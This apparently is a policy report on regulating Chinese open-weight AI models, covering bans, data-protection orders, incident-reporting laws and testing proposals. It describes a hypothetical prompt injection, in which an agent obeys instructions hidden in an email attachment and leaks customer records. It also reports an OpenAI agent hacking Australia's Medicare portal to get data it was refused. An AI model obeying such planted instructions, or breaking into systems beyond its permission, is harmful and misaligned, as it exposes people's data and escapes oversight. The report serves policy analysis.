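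A ban could make the developer remove the weights from its own Hugging Face page and stop releasing updates in Europe. But even a cooperative developer could not erase a copy on a telecom operator's servers, which it cannot access, or take down the many versions that other people have published.

A company that uses the weights is much easier to reach than their foreign developer. A national authority can order a European operator to stop using an unlawful AI system, whoever developed the model inside it. A ban on the model would also give banks, insurers and public bodies a strong reason to replace it, even if nobody inspected their servers. But criminals would keep their copies, and the only EU duty that could have limited the harm they do with them is the duty to test the model and reduce its risks before release, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

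### South Korea's higher threshold and lower fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Companies responsible for systems above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that compute. A model with 30 billion active parameters would have to train on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

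A foreign AI company without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of that year.

These tests depend on the company's size, whereas the EU's rule depends on the model and its licence. A large Chinese company could need a Korean representative even if all its models were open. A small developer that only publishes weights might not need one, no matter how many Korean companies used its models, because downloads produce little revenue and no reliable count of users.

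The maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large developer, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. As in the EU, the company that offers the service locally is easier for regulators to reach than the developer. A Korean telecom operator that builds a chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model must tell its customers in advance that the service uses generative AI, but the Act's safety duties for large models do not apply if the model is below the compute threshold.

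## Restrictions on DeepSeek by data-protection and security authorities

When DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the world's app stores in January 2025, the EU's duties for AI models and South Korea's AI Basic Act were not yet in force. Governments used existing laws, mainly on personal data and the security of government computers, and several acted within weeks. Most of their measures restrict DeepSeek's own app or what officials may use, and do not restrict its open-weight models. The main exception is a US order of July 2026, which also covers products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models but applies only to civilian federal agencies.

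### Italy's order of January 2025

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek a request for information on 28 January 2025. Consumer groups also complained about the storage of personal data in China (Corriere Toscano, *Altroconsumo ed Euroconsumers segnalano DeepSeek al Garante Privacy*). DeepSeek replied to the Garante on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

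The Garante rejected this because people in Italy could still use the website, and the GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered two DeepSeek companies to limit their processing of data from people in Italy, in effect a block on the service. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches, which include:

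- an incomplete privacy policy, available only in English;
- no clear legal basis for each use of personal data;
- storage in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires;
- no representative in the EU;
- inadequate answers to the authority's questions.

The Garante's order took effect immediately and has no end date. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni* reported about a year later that the apps were still unavailable in Italy. The Garante mentioned the order in its report on its 2025 work, according to Diritto.it's *Garante Privacy 2025*, and there is no public sign that the regulator has lifted it.

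Meanwhile, Italy's competition authority was negotiating with DeepSeek over false answers. It closed that case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian below the chat box and extra ones on medical, legal and financial answers. The warnings are useful only if people in Italy still use the chatbot, so the two authorities seem to have been working on different assumptions. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that DeepSeek also promised to reduce false answers through better data filtering and further training. Better training could improve the weights of later models that companies download, whereas the warnings appear only on the website.

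### South Korea's conditions for the app's return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced an investigation in early February 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked some Korean rules and, on the PIPC's recommendation, stopped new downloads from 15 February.

The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent (The Express Tribune, 2025). Users' prompts went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek defended the transfers as necessary to improve the service, but that the PIPC saw no need to send entire prompts. DeepSeek said it had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April.

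The PIPC's findings are stronger evidence than the Italian order, which relied mainly on DeepSeek's privacy policy and its brief reply. The PIPC established that prompts had gone to another company, but not that Chinese officials had read them.

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of a correction order and it would have to report its progress. DeepSeek had already introduced age checks during the inspection. It accepted some of the recommendations, published a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

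The app has apparently remained available since. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the entry refers to a finding that the PIPC issued during a competition for good public administration. That finding is weak evidence that DeepSeek met every condition.

The Garante had used similar pressure on OpenAI in March 2023, when it forced ChatGPT to stop operating in Italy. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within weeks. This approach works when a company wants access to a market enough to change its service, as DeepSeek evidently did in South Korea. It is less effective against a company that says it has no plans to enter the market.

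### Germany's request to Apple and Google

A German data-protection commissioner said in June 2025 that Germany had asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their app stores over data safety concerns. Removal would not require DeepSeek's cooperation, but it would affect only the app, and people could still use the website in a browser. It is unclear whether either company complied, and a Reuters list of national measures in Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026) gives no outcome for the request.

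### Bans for officials

A government can decide what runs on its own equipment without first proving that a supplier broke the law, so it can quickly ban officials from using a product. Newsmax details the national bans below, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* covers the three American states.

| Government | Date | What it covers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
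| Australia | February 2025 | All government devices | Security |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Use by government departments | Security, censorship and data reaching China |
| New York, Virginia and Texas | By March 2025 | Government devices | Access to sensitive information |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | All DeepSeek services in public administration | Data security |
| Netherlands | By July 2025 | Civil servants' use of the app | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |

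The bans in Australia, Taiwan and the three states were still in place in October 2026, according to ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) also lists Czech and Dutch restrictions that month.

Many of the rules cover DeepSeek's app or online service. In March 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department told its staff not to download, view or access DeepSeek's apps and websites. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a provision that Congress adopted in December 2025 bars the DeepSeek application, "or any successor application or service", from national security systems in the intelligence community. Neither rule clearly covers a DeepSeek model running on an American company's cloud under another name.

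### The US order on civilian federal systems

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further by ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek AI products. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude technology it considers a supply-chain risk. An inter-agency council had recommended the order. It took effect in July, but MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS made it public only on 19 October.

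Civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they already have. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Reuters reported that the purchase ban covers third-party products too, although the quoted wording of that ban does not mention them. This makes little practical difference, because an agency would have to remove such a product as soon as it installed it.

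The order does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence community or national security systems, which come under separate authorities. Agencies had 60 days from the order's date to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended about four weeks before the order became public. The secretary must review the order every year, and it was still in force in late November 2026.

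The order is difficult to apply to products that do not disclose their base model. An agency using a tool like Cursor's Composer 2 would not know it had anything to remove. The phrase "developed using" is also vague. It clearly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but it could cover ordinary software whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the challenge would be to make such requirements clear and technically enforceable.

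### The difference between restricting an app and restricting weights

An authority can order DeepSeek to change its app and website, which the company controls, or ask an app store to stop distributing the app. DeepSeek does not control model weights that others have downloaded.

| Measure | DeepSeek's own service | A company's self-hosted copy | A product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
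| Italy's order | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea's conditions | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Germany's request | App only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bans for officials | Covered for officials | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| US order | Covered in civilian agencies | Not covered | Covered in civilian agencies |

The Italian order applies to processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". An Italian bank that ran a DeepSeek model on its own servers would be the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It would still have to follow the GDPR, but most of the breaches the Garante found would not arise, because the data would not go to China and the bank could write its own privacy policy in Italian.

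In the United States, many officials have been unable to use DeepSeek's app on government devices since early 2025, while companies have remained free to run its models. CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* notes that DeepSeek's open models are widely available in the country and mostly free to use. The July order changed nothing for private companies with no federal customers, but it gave companies that sell software to civilian agencies a reason to avoid DeepSeek's weights.

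Restricting the app also does not stop criminals from using the models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The PIPC's conditions protect people who type personal information into the app, so they could not have prevented this attack.

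Data-protection law can sometimes provide grounds for deleting a model. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) used an unlawful transfer of data to China to justify the deletion of a model in a case about the Korean payment company Kakao Pay. A similar order could require DeepSeek to delete its own copy of a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, but would not affect copies held by others.

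### What the authorities examined

None of these authorities has said publicly that it tested DeepSeek's models for dangerous capabilities before acting. The Garante and the PIPC examined the handling of personal data, and Italy's competition authority examined DeepSeek's warnings to users about false answers. Authorities that banned officials from using DeepSeek mostly cited data security.

DHS raised concerns about the models themselves, warning that they could generate harmful content and "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the research it cited on vulnerabilities concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, which an agency running downloaded weights would not use. Its other main arguments were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to companies' infrastructure, and that prompts could reveal sensitive information. These are good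 reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's own service, but they have little bearing on a copy running on an American server. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that the order cites risks but does not establish that DeepSeek transferred government data.

In February 2025, the security company AppSOC reported that DeepSeek's R1 readily generated viruses and malware, and advised businesses not to deploy it. CAISI published its own tests of DeepSeek's safeguards later that year.

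Data-protection authorities could act first because they did not need test results on the model. The Garante already had the power to restrict data processing, and it could find several breaches by reading a privacy policy and checking whether a website worked. It also knew which companies ran the service and where to send the order. It issued the order two days after its first request, whereas CAISI's results on R1 came months after the model's release. Even with those results, no European regulator could have used the AI Act to make DeepSeek fix R1's safeguards in 2025, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for such models.

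### Effect on use, and the charge of discrimination

There are no public figures on how many people or agencies stopped using DeepSeek because of these measures. In Italy, the company withdrew its app after the Garante's first questions but before the order. Chinese models' share of EU traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter still rose sharply in the year to summer 2026, so restrictions on DeepSeek's app did not prevent European developers from adopting Chinese models. OpenRouter's figures exclude the app's users, so they cannot be used to determine whether the measures reduced use of DeepSeek's own service.

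Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, argues in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the US government can keep open models out of federal agencies but cannot contain their wider adoption. He also expects such bans to raise compliance costs and political risks for American companies that use Chinese models. Cursor's plan to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" supports this prediction.

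China's commerce ministry called the US order discriminatory, demanded its withdrawal and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

The charge of discrimination is weak against the privacy and consumer authorities, which have also pursued non-Chinese companies. The Garante acted against ChatGPT two years before it acted against DeepSeek. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek, Mistral e NOVA AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Italy's competition authority obtained similar promises about false answers from the French company Mistral. The PIPC brought a case against Kakao Pay, a Korean company.

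The security measures are harder to defend on this ground, because some depend openly on the supplier's country. The Dutch government, for example, refers to countries with offensive cyber programmes. DHS in effect answers that Chinese law creates a risk that American suppliers do not pose. In May 2025 DHS also stopped its own staff from using American commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*. But DHS's memo on the change referred staff to an internal chatbot built with commercial AI technology, and it did not exclude any American developer from the rest of the government.

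CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the department's concerns about privacy and data collection could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. The order names only DeepSeek, which is hard to explain if the problem is Chinese law. The two House chairmen want to extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers. The order also does not affect the federal website that was using an Alibaba model in September.

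## Who reports when a foreign model causes harm

Governments test and ban models to prevent harm. When harm happens anyway, they depend on someone to report it. For a self-hosted model, this is almost always the company running the model.

### A hypothetical leak

Suppose a mobile operator runs a customer-service agent on its own servers. The operator downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, retrained it on old support conversations, and let it look up accounts and send emails. An attacker writes in about a bill and hides instructions in an attachment. Over a weekend, the agent follows them and emails the attacker the names, addresses and call records of 40,000 customers. This could happen even with a model that resists publicly known attacks, since CAISI found that attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 worked better than those.

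The operator holds nearly all the evidence, but might not notice it. The agent used its own valid login, so its activity would look like ordinary work unless someone had limited how many accounts it could open. The operator might first hear of the leak from a customer's complaint. Its staff would then have to compare the emails with everything the agent had read to discover that it had obeyed planted instructions. They could easily blame a stolen password and stop investigating. The developer in China would have no record of the conversation and might not know that the operator used its model.

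### If the operator is in Malaysia

Two Malaysian laws could apply. The first, the Cyber Security Act 2024, requires a company that runs "national critical information infrastructure" to notify the National Cyber Security Agency and the lead authority for its sector as soon as it learns of a possible incident. The company has six hours to send basic details and 14 days to send a fuller account. Failing to notify is punishable by a fine of up to RM500,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. Telecoms is one of the critical sectors, but the duty covers only incidents that affect critical systems. The customer database might count as a critical system, but a customer-service agent is less likely to.

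The Personal Data Protection Act is a better fit. Since June 2025 it has required companies to notify the data-protection commissioner within 72 hours of a breach that is likely to cause significant harm. Official guidance treats a leak affecting more than 1,000 people as significant, so this leak would qualify. The operator would then have up to seven more days to tell the customers likely to be harmed.

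Neither law specifically requires the operator to identify the AI model, or to warn the developer and other companies that use the model. The authorities would learn that customer records had leaked, but perhaps not that the same attack could work elsewhere. The AI bill that Malaysia is drafting would create a separate mechanism for AI incidents, but the government has not published the details.

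### If the operator is in an EU state

An operator in an EU state would have to file more reports. EU privacy rules for telecom companies require it to tell the national authority about a personal data breach within 24 hours, where feasible. Most other companies have 72 hours under the GDPR. NIS2, the EU's main network-security directive, separately requires reports of "significant" incidents, including those that could cause considerable damage to other people. The operator would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these overlapping duties, so the deadlines may change.

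The AI Act adds little in this case. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A large leak could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, including data protection. But even a developer with this duty would first have to learn of the leak, and the Act does not require the operator to inform the developer.

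Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The operator is the customer-service agent's provider, but the agent is unlikely to be high-risk, and the high-risk rules do not begin until December 2027.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply to some developers. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. It is unclear whether downloadable weights count as such a product, and the Act largely exempts free open-source software that its makers do not profit from.

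### Which rules would apply

Since 1 November 2025, national rules in China have required companies that run networks there to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. These deadlines are among the shortest anywhere, but the rules would not apply here because the operator's servers are outside China and the developer's own network has had no incident. A leak of 40,000 records would also be too small, since personal data leaks are reportable only if they affect at least a million people.

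| Rule | Trigger | Who must report | Deadline | Who must report the hypothetical leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" with a frontier model | Model's developer | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, as in California | Model's developer | 72 hours | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Model's provider | Without undue delay | Developer, if the model has systemic risk and it learns of the leak |
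| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | System's provider | 15 days; sooner for deaths or disrupted infrastructure | Nobody |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Operator | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Deployer, if the incident is significant |
| EU telecom privacy rules | Breach of personal data | Operator | 24 hours where feasible | Deployer |
| Malaysia's Cyber Security Act | Incident affecting critical systems | Company that runs them | Immediately; details in 6 hours and 14 days | Deployer, if the system counts as critical |
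| Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act | Breach likely to cause significant harm | Company responsible for the data | 72 hours | Deployer |
| China's incident measures | Serious incident on a network in China | Network's operator | Usually 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Nobody |

The rules that clearly apply cover data and networks. The officials who would learn of the leak under these rules can make the operator secure its systems, but they do not normally test AI models.

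If the operator had used the developer's API, the developer would have had the prompts on its own servers and might have spotted the attack. If the developer were processing the data for a European operator, the GDPR would require it to tell the operator about a breach on its side without undue delay.

### What California and New York ask developers to report

The two American state laws put the duty to report on developers. New York's does not regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Both laws count only serious events as incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes triggers such as harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore probably not have to report the hypothetical leak even if it had made the model.

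Summaries of California's law disagree about which developers must report incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine says only "large" frontier developers must, whereas Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says all frontier developers must. The law's text, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, supports Brookings. It sets up one channel for any "frontier developer" to report incidents and another for large developers to submit confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Other duties depend on the developer's size. New York's threshold is $500 million in revenue, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than that, but a start-up might not.

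The laws can apply to foreign companies. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* describes New York's law as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A Chinese model running on a New York company's servers could therefore qualify if it met the definition of a frontier model.

A member of the public can also use California's channel, according to a copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes the same option in New York. A Malaysian operator could presumably send a report, but the prescribed contents are brief:

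- the date of the incident;
- why it qualifies;
- a short description;
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

California may share the reports it receives with its legislature, its governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but foreign regulators are not on that list. California must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Foreign regulators will be able to read these summaries, but they may not reveal whether a company in the regulator's own country uses the model in question.

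### Whether Chinese models reach 10^26 operations

Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The figures in the next table are calculated from numbers the developers have published, using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token.

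| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10^24 | 6.8% |

These four models are almost certainly below the threshold. The estimates leave out most of the reinforcement learning and rely on the developers' own numbers, but they would have to be too low by a factor of about 15 for GLM-5 to reach the threshold, and by a factor of 30 for V3.

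The largest models of 2026 are harder to place. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have at least 2 trillion parameters in total. Suppose a model had 3 trillion, used 5 percent of them for each token (about the same share as V3) and trained on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25

That is a little under half the threshold, and a long reinforcement learning run could add much of the remaining compute. The biggest Chinese models are therefore probably still below 10^26, but this is much less certain than for the four models in the table. China's draft export controls reportedly use the same figure, so officials in Beijing seem to expect some Chinese models to reach it.

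Computing power is also a poor guide to which models can do harm. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but GLM-5.2 probably falls well below California's computing threshold, since it comes from the same series as GLM-5. In that case, Z.ai would not have to report to California even if the model caused deaths there.

According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature found that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

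New York came closer to covering such models. The bill its legislators passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. If American allegations of large-scale distillation are right, that might have covered some Chinese models, although a regulator would have had to prove where the training data came from. The final law follows California's definition instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

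### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI takes part in the main testing arrangements and keeps detailed logs, but took 83 days to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

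Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

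OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. The break-in at Hugging Face had prompted the search, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about the breach nine days after the email.

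Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it is better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

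A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If the clock had started on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. Probably neither law would have required a report, because nobody died or was injured. A deadline also would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but had not found it, because a duty that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not require the developer to look for one.

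Searching for incidents is also expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Few smaller developers could afford a search on that scale.

The developer of a self-hosted model has no such logs to search. In the hypothetical case, the Chinese company could truthfully say for years that it knew of no incident, and a reporting deadline that runs from when it learns of one would never start. The operator would have the logs but might not recognise what they meant. The victims would depend on the operator's diligence, as Services Australia depended on OpenAI's.

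The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A deadline for developers would not solve the slow handling of the email, since even a prompt warning does little good if staff check the inbox once a day.

### Voluntary reporting and public databases

Some incidents become public even though no one is legally required to report them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news reports. In February 2025 it also published a common format for describing incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. Malaysia and the EU could compare cases more easily if they both adopted the format, but the OECD cannot make a company file a report.

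The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review them. Like the OECD's monitor, it relies heavily on press coverage and developed around English-language sources, so a leak covered only by Malay or Thai newspapers is less likely to appear in either. If the operator told reporters only about a "data breach", even good local coverage would not reveal that an AI agent was involved, let alone which model it used. A small number of recorded incidents involving Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that those models cause little harm.

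### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. It also announced a dialogue on AI risks, due to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council confirmed both the next day. Apart from the American insistence on "super intelligence", the two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, and neither defines an AI incident.

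Analysts expect different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach in China similar to the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

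Triolo adds that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's cybersecurity measures provide some of this, but they cover damage to networks in China, not dangerous behaviour by a model as such. The United States has the California law, soon to be joined by New York's, but no general federal reporting duty for AI developers. Without one, Washington might learn about an American agent in a Chinese network only if the company volunteered the information, as happened in Australia.

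According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

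Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. Bessent emphasised a different result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

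The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December there was no public account of that meeting, or any sign that either government had used the channel. Malaysia and the EU are not part of the arrangement. If a Chinese developer learned of a dangerous flaw in its model and told Beijing, Beijing could warn Washington through the channel, but the published terms would not require either government to warn the operator whose agent was leaking records.

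## Proposals for closing the gaps

There appears to be no published safety test of Airbnb's customised Qwen models or of Cursor's Composer 2, and Malaysia has not said which model its state AI cloud will run. Several proposals would add checks in cases like these. The most detailed come from Washington, so they would help American buyers more than Malaysian ones.

| Proposal | What it adds for Malaysia's state cloud | What it adds at Airbnb and Cursor | What it adds for a self-hosted copy |
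|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in sensitive American systems | Nothing | Limits on federal work | Removal from the systems covered, if someone can identify it |
| US government test within 72 hours of release | A public result for the original model | A public result for the original model | A result for unmodified copies |
| Test standards for cloud hosts | Nothing, unless an American host runs the model | The host's test results, if an American host runs the model | Nothing |
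| Duties on deployers | A test of the finished service, if Malaysia adopts them | A test of the finished product, and disclosure of its base model | A test of the copy as modified |
| Shared testing by governments | A result that does not depend on one power, perhaps in Malay | More evidence on the original model | More evidence on unmodified copies |
| American alternatives | Another supplier | Another base model | Another model to download |

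### Banning Chinese models from sensitive systems

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash made 12 recommendations in November 2026. The recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An earlier bill to keep AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries out of the federal government had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Associated Press' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

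The committees' chairmen want to act before the models become hard to remove, and they give the example of the Chinese drone maker DJI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, police departments, farmers and power-grid operators already relied on DJI drones by the time the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

Airbnb could probably continue as before, because answering guests' questions is neither federal work nor an obvious part of critical infrastructure. A contractor using Composer 2 on a federal project would have to stop only if it knew the product was built on Kimi, so the ban would depend on the committees' separate proposal for an AI bill of materials. An American telecom operator might have to replace a Chinese model that controls its network, but U Mobile in Malaysia could still install the same model.

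The ban does not require any testing, so an agency could comply by replacing Qwen with an American model that nobody has tested for the job.

Critics say that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds that an outright ban could conflict with constitutional protections for free speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. However, the committees are proposing a narrower measure, and a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys and runs. Testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger, so the operator of a power grid has good reason to avoid a developer that a hostile government could pressure. This argument is much weaker for office work, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

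China treats American models similarly. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, it has not approved any for domestic use, and its authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws.

### A government test within 72 hours

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes six recommendations. The first is that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from seven leading developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Each assessment would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials, and allies where appropriate, would receive the classified parts within 96 hours.

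None of CAISI's five published assessments met this deadline. They took from seven days, for Kimi K3, to about eight months, for DeepSeek's R1.

Slow decisions explain some of these delays. Daniel Remler of CNAS, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department when R1 came out, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested the model within a week, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. But CAISI did not finish testing GLM-5.2 until 22 days after its release, so CAISI would have missed the deadline by almost three weeks even if it had published the results immediately.

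A three-day assessment would therefore have to be much less thorough. The Kimi K3 test took more than twice as long and covered cyber capabilities but not agent hijacking or censorship, two of the three subjects that CNAS considers the minimum. A quick test could also make a model look safer than it is by relying on publicly known hijacking attacks and missing the tailored ones that worked better against GLM-5.2.

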